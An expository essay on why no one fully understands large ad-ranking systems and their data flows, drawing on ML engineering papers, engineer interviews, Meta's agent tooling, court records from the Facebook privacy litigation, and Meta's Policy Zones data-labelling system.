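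In a direct loop, a model shapes its own training data, as Snap's did by learning only from ads that had won its auctions. This can make two different features look like copies. Suppose x1 is how well an ad suits a person and x2 is the ad's position on the page. If the old model always put the most suitable ads at the top, x1 and x2 rise and fall together in its log, and it is hard to separate their effects on clicks when training the next model.

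*LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) gives a common way to separate them:

P(click) = P(the item is relevant) × P(the person looks at that position)

Suppose ad A is relevant to 4% of people and is at the top, where everyone looks. Ad B is relevant to 6% and is lower down, where only half of people look. A gets clicks on 4% of showings and B on 3%, so a model that learns from raw clicks will keep ranking A first, even though it is less relevant. Dividing B's click rate by 0.5 recovers the 6%, but this requires a good estimate of how many people look there.

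Engineers are still working around this problem. The model in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) gets each ad's true position during training. When it scores new candidates, the system treats each one as if it will appear at the top.

Engineers know that position is a cause, but *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which the likely cause was invisible. The researchers wanted to know whether a strong ad at the top of the page helps or hurts the ad below it. They took 2,000 pages where the existing model had predicted a low chance of a click on the top ad and 2,000 where it had predicted a high one, then counted clicks on the second ad.

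| Model's estimate for the top ad | Click rate of second ad, all pages | Where the second ad's own estimate was low | Where the second ad's own estimate was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, a strong top ad seems to help the second ad, but within each of the two smaller groups it seems to hurt it. The likely explanation is that people searching for something to buy click more on every ad. Strong ads also tend to appear together on their pages, which makes it look as if one ad helps the other.

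The differences in the table could be due to chance, by the usual test for comparing two proportions, so the table is better as an illustration than as evidence about how ads compete. But if a strong top ad does hurt the second one, a new model that accounts for this will be more accurate. It will also give many second ads lower scores, and some of those ads will fall below the minimum for a place above the search results and move to the side of the page. Bottou and colleagues thought the more accurate model would therefore probably bring in fewer clicks and less money.

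### What randomised traffic can recover

They described the whole process, from a person's intention to the company's revenue, as a chain of eight equations. The system's designers know six because they wrote them. The other two, which describe how people choose what to search for and what to click, are unknown because human behavior is not sufficiently documented.

Random choices let engineers estimate the effect of a change without knowing those two equations. Suppose the system tosses a coin for each page and puts either two or three ads above the results. Pages with two ads get 0.10 clicks on average, and pages with three get 0.12. Engineers can then calculate that if 80% of pages had had three ads, the average would have been 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.116 clicks a page. People who want to buy something are equally likely to land in either group, so they can't distort the comparison.

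Bing did this with the minimum score that an ad needs for a place above the results. On each page, the system multiplied the minimum by a random number that averaged 1 and usually fell between about 0.5 and 1.7. Over five weeks Bottou and colleagues collected 22 million pages. To estimate what a different setting would have done, they gave each page a weight:

weight = probability of this random number under the new setting / probability under the setting in use

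The method gives more weight to pages that would have been more common under the new setting and less to the others. To check it, they lowered the minimum by about 18% for a second group of pages, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. The random changes slightly increased the number of ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. They could also use the same log to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the experiment began, such as what would happen if the minimum changed only for certain searches.

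The estimates became much less certain outside the range the random numbers had covered. They also treated each page as a separate event and ignored how people and advertisers react over time. A company might earn more this week by showing more irrelevant ads, but lose the money later because people learn to ignore its ads. Bottou and colleagues proposed ways to estimate some of these reactions but had not yet put the full programme into practice.

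Bandit algorithms mostly use options that have worked but keep trying others whose value is uncertain. Sculley and colleagues considered them the theoretically correct answer to direct feedback loops but doubted they would scale to the number of choices in real systems.

### Aircraft and operating systems

Plenty of other technology is too complicated for one person to understand. No engineer can explain every part of an airliner, and a modern operating system has tens of millions of lines of code. People rely on both every day, so it isn't obvious why an advertising model should be more worrying.

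Some of the problems described here also occur in ordinary software. Sculley and colleagues took several of their categories from earlier work on conventional programs, including undeclared consumers, which engineers already called visibility debt. One of their examples has no obvious connection to machine learning: the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code still in its system.

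The best reply is that the parts of an aircraft have specified behaviour. The specification for a fuel pump sets how much fuel it must deliver, and at what pressure and temperatures. The engine's designers can rely on those figures without knowing how the pump works, and an inspector can test the pump on a bench. Wu and colleagues argue that learned models rarely work like this because nobody has specified exactly what they should do. Sculley and colleagues add that this is unavoidable, since engineers turn to machine learning when they can't write down the behaviour they want without using data. In the first example, no one could write a specification for the weight on x1, because a value of 0.5 is right only as long as x2 supplies the other half.

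That reply is strong but easy to overstate. Wu and colleagues say that improving a well-designed software module is guaranteed to improve the whole system. But a faster module can expose a timing error elsewhere, and programmers often come to depend on behaviour that isn't in any specification. Specifications reduce these problems without eliminating them, and they make it easier to decide which part is at fault.

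Many parts of an ads system can have specifications too. If x2 had come with a written rule about its units and normal range, an automatic check could have caught the doubling before it reached the model. A company can also require every team that reads the scores to register. The difficulties specific to machine learning are in the trained weights and in models that have adapted to one another's errors, while the rest are ordinary engineering problems.

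### Whether a group can know what no member knows

Even if nobody understands the whole system, perhaps the company's staff do collectively. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) considered this question in *Epistemic Dependence*, using a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. According to one of the physicists, many of the authors would not know how a given number in the report had been calculated.

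Hardwig reduced the situation to a chain of five people. A knows one fact and B knows another. C takes A's word and draws a conclusion from it. D combines C's conclusion with what B says to reach the final result, and E trusts D. Nobody has checked all the evidence. If most modern science counts as knowledge, then either D and E know the result without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no single member does. Hardwig left the choice to the reader, though he thought the second answer might be easier to accept.

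Dewitt, in *Group agency and epistemic dependency*, replied that a group and an individual can both hold a belief, with the individual relying on the group much as one person relies on an expert. Shieber, in *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology*, considered whether the justification for a belief can be spread across many people, starting from the 19th-century mathematician Charles Babbage's writing on the division of mental labour. Babbage described a French project to calculate mathematical tables, in which a few mathematicians chose the formulas and most of the workers only added and subtracted. The tables could be reliable even though most of the people who made them couldn't have explained them.

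If these philosophers are right, a company may understand its ads model even if no engineer can explain it. But Hardwig also required every chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence. There may be no such person when the question is why a large network has its particular weights. Training set those weights, and the engineers who ran it never had a reason for each one.

Relying on experts is also harder for outsiders. Hardwig thought a layperson could reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer. Other experts can test that expert's arguments, but a layperson can only decide whether to trust the expert. A judge or regulator who depends on the company's own engineers is in this position.

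Questions about data are different, because somebody usually does know each piece. The physicists had to fit their knowledge together when they met to argue over their draft, but a company may never hold such a meeting. When x2 doubles, its owners know about the new units, the model's team knows that the weights are near 0.5, and the marketing team knows that it is suddenly sending far more emails. Together, those facts explain the extra emails. But if the marketing team has never told anyone that it uses the scores, the other two teams don't know to ask it, and nobody at the company learns why the emails went out.

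## Interviews and company reports: how knowledge is divided among engineers

The company in the last example could have explained the extra emails if three of its teams had shared what they knew. Researchers who interviewed engineers at real companies heard about many similar gaps. Most of the interviewees worked on other products, so much of what they said applies to advertising only by analogy.

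The study closest to advertising is *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, for which Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for 45 to 75 minutes each. All 18 had worked on models in live use, and two managed engineers working on ads at companies with 1,000 or more employees. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online forums, and 18 interviews can't show how common a problem is. But the two managers described how ads teams pass on what they know, which the engineering papers barely cover.

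### Inside two advertising teams

One of the ads managers said that as the team matured, its engineers changed the model's code less and less. They made most changes in configuration files, which are lists of settings that the code reads when it runs. The other manager described a similar routine, in which engineers take an existing model, change some settings and train it on the existing machines. Engineers who edit only the settings can't accidentally break the code. They can also improve an ads model many times without reading the code that builds it.

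New engineers learned partly by watching their colleagues. At the first manager's company, engineers took turns being on call to handle alerts about the live models. Many alerts were false alarms, and it took experience to know which ones mattered. Newcomers "freak out" on their first shift, the manager said, so every shift had two people, one of whom was there to watch and ask questions. The company had also built a tool that counted how often engineers had ignored each alert, but the count didn't show why they thought it was safe to do so.

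Some of the reasons for a model's design came from outside the engineering team, so an engineer may need to ask a lawyer why an obviously useful feature is missing. The same manager estimated that 40% to 50% of ideas for new features reached a first launch, and that the company then dropped about half of those for legal or privacy reasons or because of other complications, leaving about 20% to 25% of the original ideas.

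That manager was one of seven interviewees who complained about undocumented knowledge. The other six worked in fields such as cybersecurity and cloud computing. One said that to make a single change, "you have to hold so much context in your brain". Another said the team learned things faster than it could write them down, and that people didn't want to read several versions of the documentation. A third had inherited models so old and poorly documented that it was unclear what they should be doing, so an engineer couldn't easily tell whether they were working.

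Written explanations can be unreliable too. Four of the 18 interviewees, none of them in ads, described finding a change that worked, launching it, and only then trying to explain why it worked. One said people try everything and then "backfit some nice-sounding explanation for why it works". Shankar and colleagues thought these explanations could help a team agree on what to try next, even if they were false. Such explanations are much less useful to an investigator, who might find a confident account of a feature in the company's files and have no way to tell that somebody came up with it after the test.

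*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) uses the same 18 interviews, so it doesn't add to the sample. Interviewees described running live models as harder to automate than building them, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Teams inspected alerts, approved each stage of a launch and added rules by hand.

### When the builders leave

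An engineer at a small company told Shankar and colleagues that nobody touched some parts of a pipeline that were already running, and that the developer who knew most about them had left. Other teams relied on hand-written limits for their data, such as the highest plausible value of a feature, and struggled to maintain them as the employees who knew the right limits moved on.

Nahar, Lewis and two colleagues interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021). Two interviewees at one organisation blamed poor documentation for the loss of knowledge, and even of a model, when staff left.

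These are anecdotes, and neither study measured how many people left or what their departure cost. But departures matter in a system that lasts for decades, as a simple calculation shows. If each engineer has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, a figure chosen only for illustration, and only one engineer knows why a rule exists and tells nobody, there is a 56% chance that the company will lose the reason within five years (1 − 0.85⁵) and an 80% chance within ten. If two engineers know it, the five-year figure falls to 31%, and with three it falls to 17%.

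Better documentation may not solve the problem. In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the people who build a program have a "theory" of it. They can explain how its parts relate to the job it does in the world, why each part is the way it is, and how best to change it when the job changes. Naur thought the code and documents contain only part of this theory.

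One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. But several times it proposed additions that ignored what the compiler's structure could already do, although the documents discussed this at length. The first group spotted the problem immediately and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over without the first group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but many additions had made it useless.

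Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He thought nobody could rebuild the theory from documents alone, and that new programmers had to work closely with people who already had it. The ads manager's two-person shifts follow much the same idea.

His conclusion is stronger than his evidence, which came from a few cases he knew. Programmers do sometimes take over abandoned code and learn to change it safely. But the compiler example is a reason not to measure understanding by pages of documentation, since the second group had plenty. The argument applies to an ads model's code and pipeline but not to its weights, because training set those and nobody had a theory of them to lose.

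### Knowing only one part

A company can keep all its staff and still have nobody whose job covers the whole system. In several of the organisations Nahar and Lewis studied, the team that built the model thought its responsibility ended when it delivered an accurate model. The team that built the rest of the product often didn't plan to test the whole product with the model in it. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how their products behaved in use.

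Data caused the most friction, because the team that built a model was usually not the team that collected its data. One interviewee worked with tables whose rows could contain 10,000 features, which other teams had added without much care. "I just cannot track 10,000 features", they said. Other teams also changed the data without telling anyone, and model builders had trouble finding someone who could explain the data to them. Someone at another organisation wanted a week or two with one person who understood the data, and called not having this one of the team's biggest problems.

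At least 22 of the 28 organisations were working on something other than ads, such as crop analysis or fraud detection. Nahar and Lewis also chose most of their interviewees from outside the largest technology companies, where they found that responsibilities were usually clearer and procedures more established. Their results may therefore exaggerate the confusion at a company like Google. But the interviewee with 10,000 features described a table about as large as Meta's, which held 13,878.

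Amershi, Begel and colleagues observed Microsoft's software teams and surveyed its employees for *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019). According to a blog summary with the same title and year, they spoke to 14 experienced leaders, then sent a survey to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists and got 551 replies (13%). About 42% of the replies came from data and applied scientists and 32% from software engineers. The difficulties they identified included entangled components and hidden feedback loops, the same problems that Google's engineers had described four years earlier. Microsoft sells search ads, so some of the respondents may have worked on them.

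Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when data errors pass from one stage of a project to the next. Shankar and colleagues summarise the work as showing that these errors compound, with results that can be disastrous in high-stakes fields with scarce resources. A well-funded ads team works in very different conditions, but the mechanism is similar because people further down the pipeline have to rely on data they did not collect.

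Dividing the work can also change what engineers feel responsible for. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers about guidelines on responsible AI. The engineers often felt that the questions in these guidelines were outside their power, competence or responsibility. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers traced this to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing how they work. Modularity makes large systems possible, but an engineer who works on one part may not know whether the data behind it are biased or what a customer will do with the result, and so may feel that neither is their concern.

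More recent work reaches the same conclusion. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) argues that poor record-keeping makes it hard to find where a failure began, so each participant can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes responsibility spread across so many roles and teams that no single person can answer for a bad outcome. Both papers are about AI in general. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) makes a similar point but takes it from Widder and Nafus, so it isn't separate evidence.

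Researchers have gathered plenty of testimony from engineers in general. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) brought together studies covering more than 4,700 practitioners. But in the interview studies described here, only the two managers definitely worked on ads.

### Recovering unwritten rules

In April 2026 Meta described an attempt to write down what engineers knew about one of its large data-processing pipelines. The company didn't say whether this pipeline served ads, but its account is unusually specific about the knowledge that had been missing from the documentation. The pipeline had more than 4,100 files in three programming languages. To add a single data field, an engineer had to keep six subsystems in step:

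- the registries of settings
- the rules that route the data
- the order in which jobs run
- the validation checks
- the program that generates C++ code
- the automation scripts

Meta had tried using AI agents to make such changes. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, reading files and running programs. The agents often wrote code that the computer accepted but that was subtly wrong. For example, two modes of the pipeline used different names for the same operation, and swapping the names produced wrong output without an error message. Dozens of values were labelled "deprecated", but an engineer who removed any of them would have broken compatibility with existing data.

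Meta then had more than 50 specialised agents document the pipeline. Some read every file and answered five questions about each module, including how people usually modified it and what knowledge was buried in the comments. Others turned the answers into 59 guides of 25 to 35 lines each, about one for every 70 files. The guides covered more than 50 patterns that, according to Meta, nobody had written down. The project also produced an index of dependencies between parts of the code.

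The agents got this knowledge from the files, a sensible place to look at a company where, as an engineer said at a court hearing, the code served as its own design document. An agent can work out from code that removing a certain value would break something, but not why engineers chose that design if the reason was never in the files and the people who knew it have left. Meta recovered useful rules for changing the pipeline safely, but a theory in Naur's sense also includes the reasons for those rules.

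AI agents did most of the quality checking too. Over three rounds of review and correction, the critic agents' average score for the guides rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5. Meta verified that all the file paths in the guides were real, but that doesn't show that the guides explain those files correctly.

In an efficiency test of only six tasks, agents that had the guides used about 40% fewer steps and less text per task, which measures effort rather than whether the resulting changes were correct. Meta also reported that guidance on complex changes, which used to take about two days of research and conversations with engineers, now took about 30 minutes. It acknowledged academic research in which AI-written guides made agents less successful on well-known public programs. Meta attributed the difference to the models having already learned those programs in training but never having seen its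 private code. That is plausible, but six tasks are too few to confirm it.

### An agent that runs ads experiments

In March 2026 Meta described how its Ranking Engineer Agent runs experiments on the company's ads ranking models. The agent gets ideas from a database of past experiments and from a second agent that studies the current model and recent research. It then draws up a plan with an engineer and estimates the computing cost. The engineer has to approve both before anything runs.

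The agent then starts the training jobs and shuts itself down until they finish, which may take days. It tests ideas separately, combines the promising ones, and uses the rest of its budget on the best candidates. Meta's engineers followed a similar sequence in 2021. If a job fails, the agent consults a list of common failures. It may drop a job that has run out of memory or whose errors are growing out of control, and it can revise the plan within set limits without human approval. It saves the settings and results for the next round. Engineers check on it periodically and make the final decisions.

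Meta reported that three engineers using the agent produced launch proposals for eight models, work that had previously taken two engineers per model. Early users produced five proposals in the time one had taken before. These are Meta's own figures from a first rollout, and they count proposals, not successful launches.

The company also claimed that the agent had "doubled average model accuracy over baseline" across six models, but did not define accuracy or the baseline. The predictions of mature ads models are unlikely to have become twice as good, since Google's engineers considered a gain of 0.1% significant. Perhaps the improvements were twice as large as those from an earlier method.

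Another part of the agent, KernelEvolve, writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a particular chip. Meta said it needed thousands of versions for its various chips and models, more than human experts could realistically tune. KernelEvolve tries hundreds of alternatives, and increased the number of predictions one ads model could make per second by more than 60%.

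It may not matter much if no engineer can explain the winning kernel, because a test can compare its output with that of a trusted reference program. Like the fuel pump in an aircraft, the kernel has a specification. A change to what the ranking model predicts has no reference output, so engineers have to judge it by scores and experiments.

In the same account, Meta mentioned a "vast and growing number of distinct models in production" and said that one ads request might pass through several families of them. The company evidently still has many models to keep track of, despite the move towards larger ones.

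### Whether people can keep up

There are good reasons to think agents will add to the knowledge a company has of its systems. The Ranking Engineer Agent stores the settings and results of its experiments, including failures, and that record remains when an engineer leaves. It also proposes an idea before testing it. If Meta keeps the original proposals, an investigator could compare the expected result with the actual one, which is impossible with an explanation invented afterwards. The agents that documented the pipeline update their guides every few weeks, so the guides may not go out of date as human documentation often does.

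The agent could also leave engineers understanding less. An engineer who handles five proposals in the time it used to take to produce one has, on average, a fifth of the time to think about each. Meta presents it as an advantage that the agent finds settings no single approach would be likely to suggest, but engineers may also find such settings harder to explain. An ads manager interviewed by Shankar and colleagues had already noticed a "compulsive need" at large companies to use all the available computers. The manager thought people ran so many experiments that they didn't think deeply about which was most valuable. An agent that launches experiments by itself makes it easier to run many of them without that thought.

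The effect of departures depends on how the three engineers divide the eight models. At the 15% leaving rate used earlier, a model understood by two engineers has a 31% chance of losing both within five years. If all three engineers understand all eight models, the chance of losing all three falls to 17%, but their departure would leave every model without an expert. If only one engineer understands a given model, the chance of losing that engineer is 56%. Meta didn't explain in its account how the engineers shared the work.

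So far the evidence for better knowledge is stronger for pipelines than for ranking models. The guides contain many rules that an engineer can check against the code, such as rules about file names. For the models, a useful test would be to ask engineers, without the agent, to predict what would happen if the company removed a change they had approved. Meta's accounts of the agent don't report such a test.

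## Testimony and leaked documents: where user data goes

A lawsuit against Facebook tested whether a company can find out where its data has gone when a court tells it to. The plaintiffs were Facebook users who sued after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data about millions of people. They asked to see what the company held on some of them, the "named plaintiffs". More than two and a half years later, the two sides were still arguing about which tables to search. (Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021, but the court papers kept the old name.)

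### From a million pages to 150 systems

The *Amended Order Regarding Production of Named Plaintiff Data* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) describes the history of the dispute. In November 2019 the plaintiffs asked for every document relating to each named plaintiff and documents identifying the outside parties with access to their information. Facebook produced more than a million pages, most of them from Download Your Information, a tool that gives any user a copy of their data. The pages mostly covered what people had done on Facebook itself.

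In August 2020 Facebook's lawyer told the court that the company also had information it had generated itself or received from third parties, and that it had never claimed to have produced all of this. Facebook then argued that the rest was outside the scope of the case and that it could not reasonably collect it. The magistrate judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, disagreed. She ruled in October 2020 that the plaintiffs could seek three kinds of data:

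- data from a person's activity on Facebook
- data from third parties about the person's activity elsewhere
- data that Facebook had inferred from either

Facebook produced nothing more in response. A year later Daniel Garrie, a technical expert the court had appointed as special master to resolve such disputes, ordered the company to list and describe the systems that might hold the plaintiffs' data. Facebook supplied a list of names without descriptions. Garrie ordered it to state what each system was for and which parts of the business used it, and Facebook appealed.

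David Pope, whose team compiled the list, said the work took more than a year and found about 150 systems. In the district court's *Order re: Facebook's Appeal of Special Master's Order* (2022), Corley found it "unlikely" that the team could have identified the systems without learning the basic facts Garrie wanted. She upheld his order, though Facebook told her it had already supplied the information.

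Facebook had put its descriptions in a table, with many of the systems' names blacked out. One system joined records of ads shown, clicks, purchases and features as they arrived, to make training data for the ads ranking models. Snap and Pinterest had described the same step in their own pipelines. Next to each system, Facebook repeated that it could not say whether a named plaintiff's data was in it, because finding out would take about as much work as finding the data itself. A plaintiff who had recently seen an ad on Facebook was presumably in the ad records, so for that system at least, there was little doubt about the answer. The obstacle seems to have been the work needed to check.

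### Two engineers and 55 systems

By February 2022 Facebook had cut the list to 55 systems, dropping internal test systems among others. On 17 February Garrie questioned two employees about the remaining systems. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, and Steven Elia, a software engineering manager, had both been at the company since 2011, according to Vice's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don’t Know What They Do With Your Data*. The Intercept, which broke the story, and Vice both dated the hearing to March, but the transcript containing the best-known remarks is from February.

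Garrie asked how hard it would be to work out which systems held a given user's ad-tracking data. Zarashaw said several teams on the ads side would have to trace it, and he doubted that any one person could give a definite answer. He was talking about where data flows, so his testimony doesn't show that nobody at Facebook understood how the ads model worked.

The two men gave several reasons. Facebook's engineers tended to build general-purpose systems that anyone in the company could use, and Elia said that the teams maintaining such a system "may not be aware of all of the specific use cases". More than 500 teams had built the thousands of programming interfaces through which apps and websites could exchange data with Facebook. When Garrie asked for a diagram of where the data went, Zarashaw said that "the code is its own design document often", and that this had terrified him when he first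 joined. He added that many of the storage systems had diagrams of how they were built, but rarely of the data that other teams had put through them.

Zarashaw also said that tracing a result back to its sources was much easier than tracing data forward to everything made from it. Suppose an engineer writes a query that reads table P and creates table Q. The query names P, so anyone starting from Q can see where its contents came from. But P contains no record of Q, so to find every copy of P, someone has to search all the queries that anyone has run, then do the same for each copy. If every table feeds three others, data from one table reaches 363 more within five steps (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243).

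To give a user their data or delete it, a company has to trace it forward to every place it went. An engineer who wants to know why a feature has strange values only has to trace the feature back to its sources. Engineers can therefore do most of their daily work without the forward search, which may be why Facebook had never built a good way to do it.

Garrie also read out a list of system names, and neither engineer knew what many of them were. "I'm learning a lot about our systems from this experience", Zarashaw said at one point. But neither claimed to be an expert on ads. Zarashaw referred Garrie to the ads targeting team for data that Facebook inferred about users, and to a specialist team for deletion requests. Facebook's lawyer offered to bring in people from other teams. The two engineers' ignorance is therefore weak evidence about what the whole company could have found out. Their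 account of how teams built and shared systems is better evidence, because they had worked that way for a decade.

It's also unclear whether they were under oath that day. The transcript's word index has no entry for "oath" or "sworn", and the court reporter's certificate doesn't mention swearing anyone in.

### What the download file left out

The plaintiffs had argued that the download file covered only activity on Facebook. In a letter of 7 March 2022, Facebook replied that the file contained all three kinds of data in Corley's ruling, though not everything of each kind. Including people's activity on other sites had taken a lot of engineering, because Facebook stored this activity as a raw log of events. Engineers had to build pipelines to group the events by person, put them in date order and make them readable.

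Two days later Garrie questioned Zarashaw and three colleagues about the file. Much of the discussion was about "observed data", such as the pages a person visits and the devices they use. Zarashaw explained that each product team chose how to store the observations its product needed. Some observations had no use. Facebook might log a visitor's IP address, for example, and never look at it again.

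An employee named Mitchell said the company deliberately left out some fields because they contained trade secrets. Another, Patel, said the file included the observations that Facebook believed were most meaningful to users. Garrie asked whether the only way to find the missing fields was to go through the products one at a time, and Patel agreed. Facebook could therefore give a person a file of their data but had no ready list of what the file omitted. The Intercept quoted Zarashaw as saying that finding what was missing would take even more work than making the file had.

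### 11,051 tables

Most of the remaining argument was about Hive, Facebook's data warehouse. Engineers who passed the company's privacy checks could query Hive and save the results as new tables. In February Zarashaw had said there was no way to find all the intermediate tables in which a user appeared. Yet by 11 April Facebook had used a tool that detects tables containing user ID numbers to produce a list of 11,051 Hive tables that might contain the named plaintiffs' data.

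The two statements are compatible, because software can detect a column of user IDs without searching it for a particular person. But the list shows that what the court could learn depended on what it asked. Nobody could identify the tables that held a particular plaintiff's data, but finding every table with user data required only a tool, and that was enough for the court to make progress.

The plaintiffs wanted the first five rows of every table, about 55,000 rows. Garrie thought those rows were unlikely to include the plaintiffs' data. In his order of 1 July 2022, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he told Facebook to provide the column names of all 11,051 tables instead. Each side would then choose 250 tables, and Facebook would search those 500 for the named plaintiffs' data. He also ordered Facebook to hand over the named plaintiffs' ad interests,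 the ads they had seen and clicked, and data on whether they were in audiences that advertisers had uploaded, even if the download file already included these.

The sample covered about 4.5% of the tables. If Facebook had picked 500 at random and found nothing new in any of them, the plaintiffs could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 66 of the 11,051 held anything new. They couldn't draw that conclusion from tables the two sides had chosen. But lawyers who have read the column names can choose the tables that look most revealing. The sample was a reasonable way to look for evidence, but it couldn't give a full account of where anyone's data was.

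### The ink and the lake

In 2021, a year before the hearings, privacy engineers in the part of Facebook that builds its ads system described the problem in an internal document. Vice published parts of it in 2022. The reporters retyped the document to protect their source, so readers can't inspect the original, but Facebook's spokesperson discussed its contents without calling it a fake.

The engineers compared user data to a bottle of ink that mixed Facebook's own data, third-party data, sensitive data and data about Europeans. Facebook had poured the ink into a lake, meaning its open data systems. "How do you put that ink back in the bottle?" they asked. They wrote that the company couldn't adequately control or explain how its systems used data, so it couldn't confidently make promises such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose", although regulators expected it to.

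Regulators expect companies to control how they use personal data because of purpose limitation, the legal rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. The rule is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. Vice recalled that Facebook had already taken phone numbers that people gave to secure their accounts and used them for advertising and friend suggestions, until researchers and journalists caught it.

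A company can break such a promise without anyone deciding to. Suppose it stores security phone numbers in one table. A team that helps people recover lost accounts copies them into a second table, alongside names and email addresses. Later an ads team finds the second table and uses it to match customer lists that advertisers have uploaded. The ads team has never seen the first table or the promise attached to it. To prevent this, somebody has to know that the phone numbers in the second table came from the first. That requires data lineage, a record of where each piece of data came from, where it went and what people used it for. Without that record, the company can't check whether it is keeping its promise.

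Facebook's spokesperson replied that the document left out the company's "extensive processes and controls", and that it was wrong to conclude from it that Facebook was breaking the law. As an example, company representatives said that when a person opted out of having certain data used for advertising, a flag recording that choice travelled with the data. They also conceded that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data.

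That objection is fair but limited. A document about what is missing will naturally cover little of what already works, and engineers seeking money for a new system have a reason to stress the faults of the old one. But the engineers were worried about promises in general, and the flag answered only one question about one use.

Meta's reply to the reports on the hearings was weaker. A spokesperson told Vice that the systems were sophisticated, so it was no surprise that one engineer couldn't say where all the user data was. An accountant at a large company can't remember every payment either, but the company keeps a ledger, and Zarashaw and Elia had described Meta as having no equivalent record for its data.

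### When it helps not to know

Facebook also had something to gain from appearing unable to find the data. In US lawsuits, a court weighs the usefulness of the evidence one side wants against the other side's burden of producing it, so a company has a stronger argument against a search that looks difficult. This argument partly worked, as Garrie concluded that for most of the systems on the original list, the burden of searching outweighed the value of anything Facebook might find.

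The plaintiffs suspected that Facebook was exaggerating. In June 2022 they accused it of withholding at least 52 snapshots of their data, made with a tool it had not told them about. They also claimed that internal messages showed archived data was easier to restore than the company had acknowledged. Facebook replied that the snapshots mostly duplicated the download files, and agreed to hand over the data. Garrie's July order made no finding on who was right.

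The leaked document makes it hard to believe that the difficulty was entirely a legal tactic. Engineers wrote it to warn colleagues that the company might mislead regulators by mistake. The engineers were asking for a budget and the company was resisting a search, so they might both have exaggerated, but for different reasons and to different audiences. They still described the same open systems and missing records.

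An anonymous former Facebook employee who read the document for Vice called it a "damning admission". He said it also gave Facebook legal cover, because repairs would cost so much that the company could "plausibly claim that they don't know what they have". He gave no evidence that anyone had planned this legal cover.

A company could gain a legal advantage from not having a full map of its user data, even if nobody planned it. Such a map is expensive to build, so managers could put it off each year for ordinary reasons, and in a lawsuit one of its first uses would be to help the other side. That advantage is limited, though, because European rules allow fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, or about $8 billion on Meta's 2025 figures. A regulator can also treat missing records as a breach in themselves, whereas a court in a lawsuit may treat them as a reason to ask for less.

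A clearer case of convenient ignorance comes from a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry. In December 2020, the commission ordered nine social media and video companies, including Meta, Snap and YouTube (EPIC, *FTC Report on Streaming and Social Media Companies Emphasizes Privacy*, 2024), to explain how they collected and used data. Its staff published their findings in September 2024 in *A Look Behind the Screens*. A summary by the law firm Hunton, *FTC Publishes Staff Report on Data Practices of Social Media* (2024), describes companies that collected and kept large amounts of data while failing to protect users adequately, especially children and teenagers.

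In a statement on the report, Commissioner Bedoya criticized some companies that used algorithms to estimate their users' ages but would only estimate ages above 13. "If you never look, you'll never find it", he wrote of their claim that they could detect a user aged 13 or 14 but not one under 13.

US law gives children under 13 extra privacy protection, so a company that knows a user is 12 has duties that it doesn't have towards a 14-year-old. Facebook's engineers could blame the size and history of their systems for what they didn't know, but it is much harder to find a technical reason for an age estimate that stops at exactly the age where the legal duties begin. The commission's evidence is more convincing here because it came from the companies' own answers, and they had no reason to invent something that made them look bad.

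### Labels that travel with the data

Meta has since built a system, Privacy Aware Infrastructure, intended to enforce the kind of promise that its engineers couldn't make in 2021. According to Meta (2024), earlier methods had failed. The simplest were to put a check wherever a program used restricted data and to keep a list of who could read each table. Engineers had to audit these checks constantly as the code changed, and a check on one table didn't protect copies in another.

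Meta then added data lineage, a graph of which tables and programs fed which others, built by analysing code, logs and queries. This helped with the forward search that Zarashaw had found so hard, but it revealed a forbidden flow only after the data had moved, and people still had to audit the tables one by one.

The newer part, called Policy Zones, checks data while programs are running. Meta explained it with an imaginary rule about bananas, but it would work in much the same way for the security phone numbers:

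1. Engineers label the table of phone numbers and write a rule that programs may use them only for account security.
2. A program reads a number from the table. Policy Zones flags this, because the program hasn't declared what it is for.
3. An engineer gives the program's request the same label. This creates a "zone" that includes every function the request calls.
4. Policy Zones now flags each place where the zone writes the number to somewhere without the label, such as a security log and a general statistics log.
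5. The engineer labels the security log, which is an allowed use, and removes the phone number from the statistics log.
6. Once there are no violations left, the engineer switches the zone from recording violations to blocking them.

If someone later adds code that copies the numbers into an ads table, Policy Zones blocks the copy. This works even if the programmer doesn't know about the promise, which is its main advantage over a written policy.

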